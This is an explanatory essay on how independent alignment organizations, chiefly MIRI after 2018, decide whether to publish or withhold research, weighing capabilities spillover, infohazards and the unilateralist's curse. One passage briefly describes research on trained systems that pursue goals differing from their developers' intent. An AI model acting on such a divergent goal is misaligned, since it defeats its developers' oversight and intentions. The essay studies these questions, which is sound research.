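# Secrecy and disclosure policies at independent alignment organizations

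## What alignment organizations risk by publishing and by withholding research

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what people want, including systems more capable than any that exist now. The large AI companies employ many of the people who work on it. Others work at independent alignment organizations, most of which are nonprofits. These organizations include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California; EleutherAI, which began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on a chat server; and Conjecture, a start-up company in London.

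When an alignment organization has a new result, it must decide who may see it. In most sciences, researchers publish by default so that others can check their findings and build on them. But an alignment finding may help some people make AI safer and help others make it more powerful, and many alignment researchers fear that very powerful AI will arrive before anyone knows how to control it. Publishing can therefore hasten the danger that the organization exists to prevent. Withholding a result leaves errors uncorrected, and safety researchers elsewhere repeat the work or never think of it.

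### Safety research that makes AI more capable

"Capabilities" is the field's word for what AI systems can do, and for research that enables them to do more. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) introduced the term "capabilities externality" for the unintended boost that safety research gives to capabilities. In its example, a researcher starts from model A and wants a higher score on some measure of safety. Model B has the higher score and is otherwise no more capable than A. Model C also has the higher score, but it is better at everything else too. Anyone who reports only the safety score will count B and C as equal progress. But C is more intelligent, which can make it more careful or more destructive, so its effect on overall safety is unclear.

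Hendrycks and Mazeika give examples of ordinary alignment work that can also improve capabilities. Training a language model on human preferences, which sounds like a way to teach it values, can amount to making it better at summarizing, answering questions and writing code, because users prefer smarter models. Truthfulness partly depends on accuracy, which is a capability, so they advise safety researchers to work on honesty and calibration (confidence that matches how often the model is right) instead. Improving capabilities can also improve safety. Pretraining, which makes models more accurate, improves several measures of robustness as well.

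They propose that researchers report how a new method affects both the safety score and a proxy for general ability, such as accuracy on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet. Their example is anomaly detection, the ability to notice inputs unlike anything in the training data. More accurate image models are usually better at it, but some methods improve detection with little change in accuracy. Only that kind of improvement shifts the balance towards safety.

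This is a case of differential progress, which means hastening progress that reduces risk and delaying progress that increases it. The definition comes from *Differential progress*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. The idea generalizes a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who offered it as an alternative to slowing all technology. *Differential technological development*, an introduction to Bostrom's proposal, discusses the worry that people will eventually develop any feasible technology. Even if they do, an alignment group cares a good deal about the order in which technologies arrive, and a delay of even a year or two may matter to it if safety work continues in the meantime.

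Some researchers object that they need to advance capabilities in order to study the safety problems of advanced systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that the rest of the field already advances capabilities without safety researchers' help, and that plenty of neglected safety problems can be studied without doing so. Their test applies less widely than their argument, though, because it suits methods that can be run on a benchmark. A theoretical insight about how minds or learning systems work can't be scored on a benchmark like ImageNet, so an organization that holds one has to guess what other people would do with it.

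### Infohazards and exfohazards

Such an insight is usually called an "infohazard". Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. He classified these hazards partly by the form the information takes. The genetic sequence of a lethal virus is a data hazard. The idea that fission could power a bomb is an idea hazard, because a well-prepared developer can work out the details, and sometimes just knowing that something is possible is enough help. Pointing out a dangerous possibility that is already in the open literature creates an attention hazard, because it saves an adversary the search. Clumsy secrecy can do the same, because a person who notices that others are hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable.

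Most of these examples involve an enemy, but the worry in alignment is closer to what Bostrom calls a development hazard, where progress in a field gives people new powers that lead to bad consequences whether or not anyone meant harm. Physicists who studied the atom out of curiosity did work that led to the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Similarly, an alignment researcher who finds a better way to train neural networks might help a well-intentioned company build something it cannot control.

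Bostrom wrote that the best response to hazardous information is often to carry on as if there were no hazard, since ignorance has dangers of its own. People worried about a line of research can also do less of it, and when the danger comes from knowing only part of the story, the remedy is to tell people more. He also warned that secrecy policies have often served the interests of insiders, and that "secrecy breeds corruption".

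Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, disliked how broadly people had come to use the word "infohazard". *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info* (Yudkowsky, 2022) gives the example of a cheap way to make nuclear weapons out of household materials. Knowing the recipe does not harm the person who knows it, and they might even profit by using or selling it, but society would prefer that nobody knew. Yudkowsky wanted to keep "infohazard" for the odder case of information that a person would rather not hear for their own sake, such as a spoiler for a book they are halfway through. He thought this personal sense had given the word "strange and mystical connotations", and he did not want those attached to the much more mundane claim that a piece of information is bad for the world.

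Yudkowsky considered "sociohazard" and a reader's suggestion of "outfohazard" before settling on "exfohazard" for information that is harmless to the person who learns it but dangerous to the world if it spreads. Another reader replied that people in biodefense already used "infohazard" in Bostrom's broad sense, that its use for information that harms the person who learns it was rare, and that Bostrom and his colleagues should keep the term. "Infohazard" has mostly remained the term in use. LessWrong's *Information Hazards*, an index of posts on the forum, lists Conjecture's "Internal Infohazard Policy", dated two weeks after Yudkowsky's post. In alignment writing, "infohazard" usually means information that would help others build powerful AI sooner, which Yudkowsky would call an exfohazard.

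### Three defaults and the things they apply to

Organizations set a default disclosure policy because arguing every case from scratch would take up most of their time. In 2018, MIRI chose to keep results internal unless someone decides to release them. Conjecture assigns each project a disclosure level of secret, private or public. EleutherAI publishes its work by default, including trained models.

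The risks of publishing or withholding by default depend on which parts of the research the policy covers. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, pointed out that a research team can release an insight without the detailed results, or a paper without its code, datasets or trained networks, and that each helps different people. They describe a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, in which people are good enough to use a publication but not good enough to have made the discovery themselves. These people gain the most from it. A deep insight most helps strong research groups that had narrowly missed it. Code matters more to weaker groups, because strong ones can rebuild it from the paper. Releasing model weights, the numbers that a network learns in training, lets anyone run, study and modify the model, and matters most to people who cannot pay for the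 training.

The main risk of publishing a test set, the questions or tasks evaluators use to measure what a model can do, is that the test becomes less reliable. If the test set goes online, developers may collect it along with the rest of their training data, and a later model may then do well from memory. A group that publishes all its papers can therefore still have good reason to keep its test questions private.

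### The value of a head start

Withholding a result seldom keeps it from the world for ever. If other people will find it anyway, the choice is about timing. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects aimed at the long-term future, includes in its digest of writing on information hazards the notion of "counterfactual rarity": how many people already have the information or will soon have it regardless. A simple model makes the notion more exact. Suppose that others would rediscover and publish the result after *T* months. From then on the world looks the same whether or not the organization published early, so only the *T* months count:

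*value of publishing now* = *T* × (*s* − *c*) + *F*

Here *s* is the monthly gain to safety from outsiders having the result, *c* is the monthly harm from its use in capabilities work, and *F* is the value of outside feedback, such as a critic finding a mistake. The organization can use its own result whether or not it publishes, so *s* counts only the gain from other people's use. The example below uses assumed numbers in arbitrary units, with *F* set at 5.

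| Safety gain per month | Capabilities harm per month | Months to rediscovery | Value without feedback | Value with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | +3 | +8 |
| 3 | 2 | 24 | +24 | +29 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | −3 | +2 |
| 2 | 3 | 24 | −24 | −19 |

Leaving feedback aside, whether publishing is good or bad depends on whether the result is more useful for safety or for capabilities, and *T* changes only the size of the net benefit or harm. "Someone will find it soon anyway" is therefore a weaker argument for publishing than it sounds, because early rediscovery shrinks the benefit of releasing the result as much as the harm. Early rediscovery does make feedback matter more. In the lower two rows, the result does one unit of net harm a month, so feedback worth 5 units outweighs the harm if rediscovery is less than five months away.

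An organization that cannot tell whether publishing a result would do net good or net harm has reason to wait, because disclosure is hard to reverse. Suppose others would rediscover the result in 24 months, and publishing now would have a net effect of either plus one or minus one unit a month until then. If the result is benign, holding it for three months to find out forgoes 3 units of benefit and delays some feedback. If it is harmful, publishing at once does 24 units of harm. This argument supports a pause only if it ends with a review.

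Another problem with the model is that *T* depends on what everyone else decides. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore the prospect of another group publishing and ask which decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". This advice is sensible when several groups would each release a dangerous result only because they expect the others to, since *T* is then short because they all believe it is short. It fits less well when the likely rediscoverers are companies that would ignore a norm among alignment researchers. An organization in that position has to estimate *T* taking those companies' behavior as given.

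### The unilateralist's curse

One group's caution may also achieve little because others can act on their own mistaken judgment. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered people who all want what is best for the world and can each take some action alone. They judge its value independently and sometimes wrongly. If the action is harmful, only one person has to overrate it and act for the harm to occur, and this becomes more likely as the number of people grows.

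If *N* groups each have a probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful release to be safe, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For example, if five groups hold the same dangerous idea and each has a 10% chance of misjudging it, the chance that the idea gets out is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%, even though every group means well. To bring the collective risk down to 10%, each group would have to cut its error rate to about 2%.

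The 41% figure applies if the five groups' errors are independent. Alignment researchers read the same forums and share many assumptions, so their mistakes probably overlap. If they overlapped completely, the risk would be 10%, the same as for a single group. For a small field, the actual risk is presumably between 10% and 41%.

Bostrom and colleagues propose several ways to counter the unilateralist's curse. Groups can share what they know, but when the decision is whether to release information, sharing it may itself cause the harm, and a group may not know who else has made the same discovery. A group can also correct for the curse privately by asking what the release is probably worth given that every other group has decided against it. In one of their examples, the possible values of an action centre on zero and the errors in estimating them are typically as large as the values themselves.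 A lone agent should then act on any estimate above zero, but the threshold rises to 0.54 with two agents and to 1 with four. Finally, groups can keep their own opinions but follow the result of an agreed procedure. American microbiologists did this in 1974, when they halted recombinant DNA research until a conference at Asilomar the following February could settle guidelines.

Bostrom and colleagues take most seriously the objection that much of what now counts as progress came from mavericks whom their peers would have outvoted. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had polled others with his security clearance. They grant that it is far from clear that their principle would have done good in the past, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* quotes this concession against them. They answer that successful acts of defiance may be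 easier to remember than failed ones, and that earlier scholars were so deferential that a push towards acting alone did them good. Modern scientists, by contrast, win prizes for being first. Bostrom and colleagues seem to be right about this in AI research, where the pressure to publish early is strong and a habit of asking other groups first would do little harm.

### Why software security is a poor guide

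People who argue for openness in AI often borrow from computer security, where people who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker first and everyone else after a delay. Shevlane and Dafoe traced the borrowing to a 2019 dispute over OpenAI's text generator GPT-2. OpenAI held back the full weights for fear of misuse and called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", using computer security's term. Critics used the same vocabulary to argue for release. A team at the University of Washington released Grover, a generator of fake news, on the grounds that malicious people could easily build their own and that defenders needed to study the threat. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 to show that holding it back was futile.

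Shevlane and Dafoe explain why the case for disclosure is good in software. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw unaided, so keeping it secret protects users less than it seems to. Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only full remedy was to replace lock systems by hand all over the world. The case for disclosure is weaker still in nuclear engineering, because a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help people build shelters.

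Shevlane and Dafoe argue that vulnerabilities in much of AI are like those in locks, which are harder to fix than those in software, because AI can imitate people and so exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone, and no one can patch people's habit of recognizing one another by voice. Detection software is only a partial remedy. When the team behind Grover, a model that generates fake news, filtered its output through a detector, the articles that slipped through were harder to catch. Screening telephone calls for fake voices would mean listening to them. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. They reason from examples without counting cases, and they deliberately exclude the wider benefits of open science.

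The framework only partly applies to alignment organizations. It deals with people who intend harm, although an appendix extends it to careless users. A company that uses an alignment paper to train a stronger model sooner is not attacking anyone, and no equivalent of a software patch can restore the lost time.

One part of the framework does carry over and improves the model of rediscovery. Shevlane and Dafoe ask separately how soon attackers and defenders would get the knowledge on their own. In alignment, this means using a different *T* for capabilities researchers and for safety researchers. In the harmful case from the table, the safety gain is 2 a month and the harm is 3. If large companies would find the result in 3 months but scattered safety researchers would need 24, publishing is worth 24 × 2 − 3 × 3, or +39, before any feedback. If the two delays are reversed, it is worth 3 ×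 2 − 24 × 3, or −66. An organization's opinion of how far ahead the companies already are can therefore determine whether it should publish, even when everyone agrees about what the result is good for.

### Attempts at a common norm

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, universities and civil-society groups, has tried to work out publication norms for the whole field. Its white paper makes six recommendations for individual researchers, leaders of research organizations, and conferences and journals. The paper favours openness by default and treats release as a matter of degree. The staff also found a practical problem with the software analogy. Someone who finds a flaw in a program knows which company to warn, but someone who learns to make realistic fake video has no one in particular to notify, and looking for the right people may reveal the discovery.

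Their suggestions for release fall between secrecy and publication. Researchers can wait until safeguards exist, release weaker versions first, share the work with vetted colleagues, or set a date to reconsider. They can also hold a result until some event occurs, such as another group coming close to the same finding. In the rediscovery model, waiting for another group to come close means waiting until *T* is nearly zero, when publishing can do little further harm but can still bring useful feedback.

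Partnership on AI also favours review inside each organization before publication, but acknowledges its problems. Researchers are tempted to avoid a slow review, and small organizations have less capacity for review than large ones. Pressure to publish biases judgment toward disclosure, though a reviewer may also find it safest to refuse. Much of the difficulty arises between organizations. A young researcher may prefer an employer with no review because open publication is better for a career. A conference may reject a paper because the team withheld its data. A company may also cite responsibility to justify a restrictive policy that is meant to protect its intellectual property.

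## MIRI's decision to keep research unpublished by default

On Thanksgiving Day 2018, MIRI announced that it would stop publishing most of its research. Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, wrote in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that most results would "remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". MIRI would usually release a result only if it expected a specific benefit to safety from doing so. Several colleagues helped write the post, but Soares endorsed it under his own name.

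MIRI had published much of its earlier work, though with some hesitation. Anna Salamon, a board member whom Soares quotes, recalled that the staff "tried paranoidly" to make sure a theory called logical induction was not dangerous before they released it. They had taken similar care with timeless decision theory, an account of rational choice. The new rule required a reason to publish a result, whereas previously staff had needed a reason only to withhold one.

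In *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, Axios (2018) called MIRI the first organization of its kind to stop openly publishing all its findings. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step was useful if only because it would generate data about the consequences. OpenAI had already predicted in its charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less.

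### The research behind the rule

MIRI calls its work "deconfusion", which Soares explained as making it possible to think about a topic without constantly and accidentally talking nonsense. He gave the example of infinity. At ten, he was puzzled that eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and wondered what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By 20, he could think about infinity clearly because he had learned the better concepts that later mathematicians had worked out. Soares believed that nobody could yet speak precisely about "aiming" a powerful AI system at a goal, and that this stopped people from even stating the alignment problem properly.

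MIRI's 2014 research agenda approached such questions through mathematics, studying agents that are part of the world they reason about and smaller than it. In 2017 MIRI began a second programme, which also involved writing software. Its most ambitious aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections by which most modern AI systems learn. MIRI wanted the alternative to be as widely applicable as gradient descent but transparent from the start. It did not have to be faster or cheaper, and Soares warned that it would not be sorting pictures of cats any time soon. He described the programme in general terms but withheld the technical details.

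### Soares's reasons for secrecy

Soares said he was explaining how he thought about the decision, not offering an argument that would lead any rational person to do the same. Much of his case was about speed. MIRI expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, to cause a catastrophe if developers built it before they understood it, and rapid progress in machine learning alarmed many of the staff. Explaining and defending unfinished work to outsiders takes time. Soares also thought that most people worried about AGI were already doing some form of outreach or trying to draw others into the field, so MIRI would do more good by working directly on the central problems.

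He thought outsiders would lose little because they had little use for MIRI's early ideas. Machine-learning researchers were not using logical induction, and people who had read MIRI's papers often misunderstood why it had done the work. He compared the current research to Michael Faraday's notebooks, which recorded his intuitions about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later condensed them into a few equations, and most scientists could wait for those instead of reading the notebooks.

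The comparison is awkward for Soares, since in his own telling Maxwell found the equations by reading Faraday. If Faraday had kept his notes inside a closed laboratory, someone there would have had to do Maxwell's part as well. The low value of rough ideas to most readers is also a better reason not to polish them than to hide them. When Bensinger (2018) shared the announcement on LessWrong in *On MIRI's new research directions*, a reader named Donald Hobson suggested that MIRI put rough scraps online once it was confident they were safe, since dedicated readers would work through them.

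Soares thought that privacy would help researchers concentrate, though he did not consider this a major reason for the policy. Isolated people have often done early work in a science, perhaps because they can develop a new way of looking at a problem without constantly translating it into other people's terms. Start-up founders gave similar accounts of working in secret. This argument persuaded Ben Pace, another LessWrong reader, who recalled the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck's account of working alone for three years. But Pace also thought the policy was very bad for outreach and for building the field.

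### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

Soares's main worry about publishing was that a successful theory of alignment might also help people build more capable AI. He used two examples from mathematics to explain when this would happen.

Soares wrote that if MIRI's insights were like interval arithmetic, it should spread them as widely as possible. Interval arithmetic keeps track of rounding errors by computing with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. If a quantity lies between 4 and 9, for example, its square root lies between 2 and 3. This takes more work than ordinary arithmetic, and the only reason to do it is to guarantee that the error is no larger than the user assumed. Someone who invents it learns something new and useful about computation without any risk of speeding up the calculations that AI systems depend on.

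Probability and statistics were central to the discovery of machine learning, and researchers still use them to understand their algorithms, even though probability theory can't itself recognize a cat in a photograph and a programmer can build a system that does without thinking much about probability. An alignment theory that played a similar role might start new lines of capabilities research, and Soares thought it much less clear that publishing one would do good.

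Nobody can easily tell in advance whether an insight is more like interval arithmetic or probability theory, and its consequences may take five or ten years to appear. Soares concluded that MIRI should be slow to release its work and the delays might have to be very long.

Soares thought the danger of seeding new capabilities mattered less if AGI was near. If deep learning, the approach behind today's leading AI systems, was already close to producing AGI, MIRI's theory would have little time to influence capabilities research, and its value would come mostly from applying it directly to deep-learning systems. But people at MIRI disagreed about how near AGI was, and Soares did not want a policy that was safe only if it was near. His other main argument, the need for haste, is by contrast strongest if AGI is near.

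### Insights that researchers avoided having

Soares wrote that many of MIRI's researchers flinched away from having ideas about alignment, because they feared the ideas might lead to capabilities and working out whether they would took a lot of effort. He considered this very damaging, since the researchers were avoiding a wide area of thought that might contain most of the deep insights they were looking for. If everything stayed private by default, they could have an idea and discuss it with colleagues before worrying about whether to publish it.

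As evidence, Soares cited MIRI's experiments with "closed" retreats and research rooms. Everyone there knew that the group would not share what they said, except perhaps after a "lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process" and with everybody's active support. Researchers reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely under these conditions. Soares said he had noticed the inhibition himself.

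These reports are weak evidence. Soares did not say how many sessions MIRI held or how many people took part, and he gave no example of an insight that the closed sessions had made possible. The participants knew what closing the sessions was supposed to achieve. Retreats also differ from ordinary working days in many other ways. In its strategy update two years later, MIRI (2020) said that small research retreats often produce an unusual number of productive conversations, and presumed that much of the retreats' energy came from their novelty and limited length.

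The 2020 update also shows why feeling productive is a poor measure of results. During the pandemic, many MIRI researchers lived and worked together in the countryside. They reported surprisingly large benefits and felt that their research went faster, yet MIRI lost hope in its main programme that same year. MIRI did credit the new arrangements with helping it to change course, so the feeling may not have been wholly mistaken, but it did not show that the research was succeeding.

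The inhibition is plausible. The LessWrong user Davidmanheim described a similar problem in biosecurity, where people avoid talking publicly about how to prevent certain threats in case they give someone ideas. He thought that keeping what one thinks about separate from what one discusses had a real downside. But even if the closed rooms worked just as the researchers said, that would support private discussion while ideas are forming, and would not do much to settle whether a finished result should stay private after someone has had time to examine it.

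### The costs Soares expected

Soares listed five ways in which the policy would make MIRI's work harder:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, because it would have fewer chances to try out collaborations.
- Researchers elsewhere would not get useful insights from MIRI as they arose.
- MIRI would receive fewer ideas and less feedback from visitors, remote scholars and other outside scientists.
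- Donors would have less work to judge it by, so raising money would be harder.
- Keeping research private would bring social costs and extra administration.

Soares expected these drawbacks to be substantial. MIRI planned to work hard on recruitment, and it already ran workshops, internships and a summer programme where staff could meet candidates. He was not very worried about slowing down outside researchers, since he thought they gained little from MIRI's unfinished ideas. He expected MIRI to face most of the remaining drawbacks in full. These had kept it from adopting such a policy years earlier, but by 2018 it was less short of money and no longer thought outreach was what it did best. On balance, he expected the policy to speed up research considerably.

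The loss of feedback is the most serious item on the list, because research groups discover their mistakes through feedback, and Soares offered no remedy for it. On LessWrong, John_Maxwell quoted a description of a NASA practice in which three teams independently write the same software and the system acts on the majority result. Each version will have bugs, but all three are unlikely to fail in the same place. He suggested that several alignment teams could likewise catch fatal flaws that any one of them had missed. However, the teams would have to be able to compare what they have built.

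Other readers were concerned about people at the start of their careers. Hobson pointed out that someone who might join MIRI in five years would prepare by reading its existing work. Another reader, TurnTrout, was planning a dissertation on related problems and said it would be frustrating to duplicate insights that MIRI already had. He still thought the policy might be beneficial.

Soares also argued that waiting would keep MIRI's options open. Its staff would later know more about which findings were dangerous and which deserved further work. They could then share each one with the general public, with other closed safety groups, or with organizations that took security seriously and were committed to the common good. He acknowledged that delay gives others less time to build on a result and makes them more likely to duplicate the work.

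But Soares named no date for a review and no event that would trigger one. Without either, a busy researcher can leave a harmless result unpublished simply because releasing it takes effort.

### Logical induction and tiling agents

MIRI's handling of logical induction, the theory that Salamon mentioned, shows how it dealt with a possibly dangerous result before it began keeping research unpublished by default. Scott Garrabrant's first-hand account, *History of the Development of Logical Induction* (2018), is less dramatic than the version people sometimes give, in which MIRI deliberated for six months over whether to publish.

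Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Garrabrant, who led the work, wanted it to give sensible odds on statements whose truth looks random to anyone without enormous computing power, such as whether some gigantic number begins with the digit 1. He also wanted its probabilities to converge and become logically consistent with one another after enough computation. In February 2016, while walking to work, he realized that both properties follow from one condition on betting. If the probabilities are treated as market prices, no gambler who starts with limited wealth, sees the prices each day and bets whenever he likes should be able to make unlimited returns. That same day, he and a colleague showed how to construct a suitable market for gamblers whose bets vary continuously with the prices.

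With the core of the theory complete, MIRI's researchers spent the next six months cleaning it up, and for much of that time they were unsure whether they wanted to publish it. By 14 September the paper was public and a blogger was discussing it (Peter, 2016, *Logical Induction*). The paper needed the cleanup anyway, and Garrabrant does not say that the doubts delayed publication. The researchers' fears also seem to have been exaggerated, at least in the short run, since Soares wrote two years later that the theory had no practical relevance to working machine-learning researchers.

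Garrabrant's history also shows what MIRI stood to lose. He began the work before he had any contact with MIRI. In 2013 he described an early proposal to Abram Demski, whom he knew from a local LessWrong meet-up, and Demski told him that it was either wrong or equivalent to a proposal of his own. Demski was right, and his version was better. He was also almost the only other person working on the problem, and the two began to collaborate. They visited MIRI the following year. Later, when Garrabrant was a MIRI contractor, writing public blog posts was a major source of motivation for him. The breakthrough came after he had joined the staff, so this history does not prove that openness produced it. But one of MIRI's main results did depend on early criticism from an outsider, and on MIRI finding two researchers who had taught themselves the subject.

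The "tiling agents" result is much harder to assess. The problem is how an AI system that builds a successor, or modifies itself, can be confident that the new version will pursue the same goals. This is difficult because a theorem in logic limits how far a consistent system can trust its own proofs. Soares reported in the 2018 post that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the problem while working mainly on the new programme. In a footnote he promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually", and said he was not putting much time into writing papers.

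MIRI's review of 2018, published in 2019, still described the paper as forthcoming. The review also announced a tiling result by another researcher, Sam Eisenstat, but this was a separate solution for agents that are uncertain about logic. Soares's paper is not among MIRI's listed highlights for 2020 either, so readers had only his word that he had solved the problem. He attributed the delay to a lack of time and never described the solution as dangerous. This suggests that the low priority MIRI gave to writing could keep a result from outsiders as effectively as a fear of misuse.

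### What MIRI still published

MIRI continued to publish some work after 2018. Its largest publication of 2018 was "Embedded Agency", in which Demski and Garrabrant presented MIRI's older mathematical agenda as several angles on one central problem. MIRI also released a paper on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people use it as a target, and a set of exercises for newcomers.

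For 2018, Garrabrant predicted how much progress MIRI's published work would show in each area of the agenda and graded the results afterwards. On his scale, 1 meant limited progress, 2 weak to modest, and 3 modest.

| Research area | Question | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | How should an agent choose when it is part of the world? | 3 | 2 |
| Embedded world-models | How can it model a world larger than itself? | 3 | 1 |
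| Robust delegation | How can it hand its goals to a successor? | 2 | 1 |
| Subsystem alignment | How can it keep its own parts from working against it? | 2 | 2 |
| Other | Work across several areas | 2 | 2 |

No area did better than Garrabrant had predicted, and three did worse. MIRI warned against treating these grades as a measure of its overall progress, because it had kept more of its research private than he expected. It then declined to make predictions for 2019, saying it could not easily predict what it would disclose. The policy therefore made MIRI less accountable, because the forecasts had been one of the few ways for outsiders to check its judgment of its own work.

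In 2019 MIRI released "Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems", which examines the danger that a trained system might itself search for ways to achieve a goal, and that this goal might differ from the one its developers intended. Evan Hubinger, a research intern, wrote it with Garrabrant and three people from outside MIRI. Under its nondisclosure policy, MIRI evidently still allowed collaboration with outsiders on subjects it was willing to discuss.

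MIRI's public work in 2020 included Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a new mathematical description of the boundary between an agent and its environment, and infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel for reasoners who may not have thought of the true explanation. Hubinger published a comparison of eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI. But MIRI said that most of its research outside the 2017 programme was also private by default, and that its public work did not represent its research as a whole.

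### The failure of the 2017 programme

In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress on the 2017 programme but disappointment with the concrete results. A year later Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He did not know whether MIRI had carried out the work badly, the problem was too difficult, or the underlying theory was wrong. Part of the reason for giving up was that the work was moving too slowly for how soon AGI might arrive. Soares and many of his colleagues still had some hope in the theory, and a few people kept trying to rescue the project while others left or turned to new experiments.

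If MIRI had published the research, outside readers might have noticed any flaws in the theory sooner, and more programmers might have found faults in the implementation. Even the brief description in the 2018 post drew a technical objection. Charlie Steiner, a LessWrong reader, doubted that any new kind of model could recognize cats or play Go without being very complicated. He wondered whether a model made of small, reusable parts that people could understand might hide some of the complexity. MIRI may already have considered all this, but Steiner could not see the design, so he could not refine his objection or find out whether it was mistaken.

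The project might well have failed even if MIRI had published its work. MIRI was a small team trying to replace the basic method of a large and successful field, and most such attempts would fail however much the team published. Its public research was also going slowly, as Garrabrant's grades for 2018 show, although that may be partly because the 2017 programme had taken much of MIRI's attention. Other alignment groups published far more, and MIRI's leaders did not think those groups had made much progress on the central problem either.

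The failure therefore doesn't settle whether the policy was a mistake. MIRI ran only one programme of this kind, and no similar team pursued the same ideas in public. The programme and the rule began within about a year of each other, so there was no long open period to compare with the closed one. The results do count against the claim that secrecy would speed up research, since Soares had predicted a significant gain and gave up partly because progress was slow. But the work might have gone even more slowly in the open.

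A detailed account of the failure could have shown other researchers which approaches MIRI had tried and where each one broke down, and let them judge which of Soares's three explanations was right. MIRI also had less reason to withhold such an account than to withhold the research itself, because Soares's fear of spillover was mostly about what would happen if the work succeeded. There was still some reason for secrecy, since some of the staff still hoped to rescue the theory and a partial insight could conceivably be useful to others. The data that Clark had hoped for in 2018 amounted to little more than MIRI's own statement that the programme had not worked.

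A MIRI employee was blunter in the EA Forum discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025). Giving a personal opinion, the employee called the research push "absolutely the right bet" but said it had resulted in "(essentially) nothing". The comment dates the push to 2020 and 2021, though MIRI's official updates say it began in 2017 and that the leadership had lost hope in it by the end of 2020.

### What became of the rule

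Malo Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) says that MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans and supporting both of its research programmes on a smaller scale. Bourgon had become chief executive in 2023, when MIRI turned towards public communication and government policy. *Announcing MIRI's new CEO and leadership team* (2023) confirmed that technical research was no longer the top priority. MIRI now wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its leaders had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time and, according to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), relatively more hopeful about governments.

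The change removed much of the research the rule had applied to. In 2024 MIRI parted ways with the Agent Foundations team, which included Garrabrant and Demski and worked on the older mathematical agenda. A commenter apparently speaking for MIRI explained under *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that the leadership did not have enough hope in that research to keep supporting it, but that MIRI still sponsored some alignment work. In a reply under an EA Forum post by Roko (2024), a member of the communications team described this remaining work as "much less than before". By the end of 2025 MIRI did only a small amount of in-house research and mainly produced a bestselling book, public appearances and draft treaties, all of which depended on reaching as many people as possible.

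MIRI does not seem to have formally ended the rule. Bourgon wrote that MIRI was expanding its research team partly to "communicate better about our results", which sounds like a change of attitude, but he did not mention the disclosure policy. Neither his update nor the 2025 fundraiser announces that MIRI will release the research it withheld. In the fundraiser discussion, the employee said that MIRI had adopted closed-by-default research "years ago" for fear of speeding up progress towards superintelligence, but did not say whether the policy still applied.

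By then Soares's reasoning gave less support to the policy. In a poll in the autumn of 2023, most of MIRI's researchers expected AGI in under ten years, with a median estimate of nine. The release of GPT-4 that year had made some of them think it more plausible that developers could build a world-destroying AI with few or no further advances in algorithms. Soares had said that spillover from MIRI's theories would matter less in circumstances close to these. With AGI expected so soon, sharing anything useful quickly would also be more important. This would have been a good time for the review for which the 2018 policy had set no date, though some of the withheld results might still have been unsafe to release.

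The fundraiser discussion also shows that outsiders knew little about MIRI's work for reasons besides nondisclosure. One commenter asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets over several years, and suggested that it could describe dangerous projects by their general type and the hours spent on them. The employee said MIRI published no exhaustive list because it wanted the freedom to try unusual projects without justifying each one, not because it feared helping capabilities. The employee added that MIRI accepted that donors who wanted a clearly defined product should give it less money.

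## How MIRI's secrecy affected donors, recruits and staff

Soares had predicted that keeping results internal would make it harder for MIRI to raise money and find researchers. MIRI's later accounts and hiring figures suggest that it had no serious shortage of either in the first two years. They are much less informative about how prospective donors and existing research staff viewed the policy.

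### A reviewer with little to review

One of the first people to face the problem was a donor who had published a review of AI safety charities every year since 2016. He read the research each group had produced and compared it with the group's budget. MIRI announced its policy a month before his 2018 review came out. He had understood that secret research would run alongside MIRI's existing programmes, but most of those programmes were now secret. He had little from 2018 to read apart from a few pieces such as "Embedded Agency".

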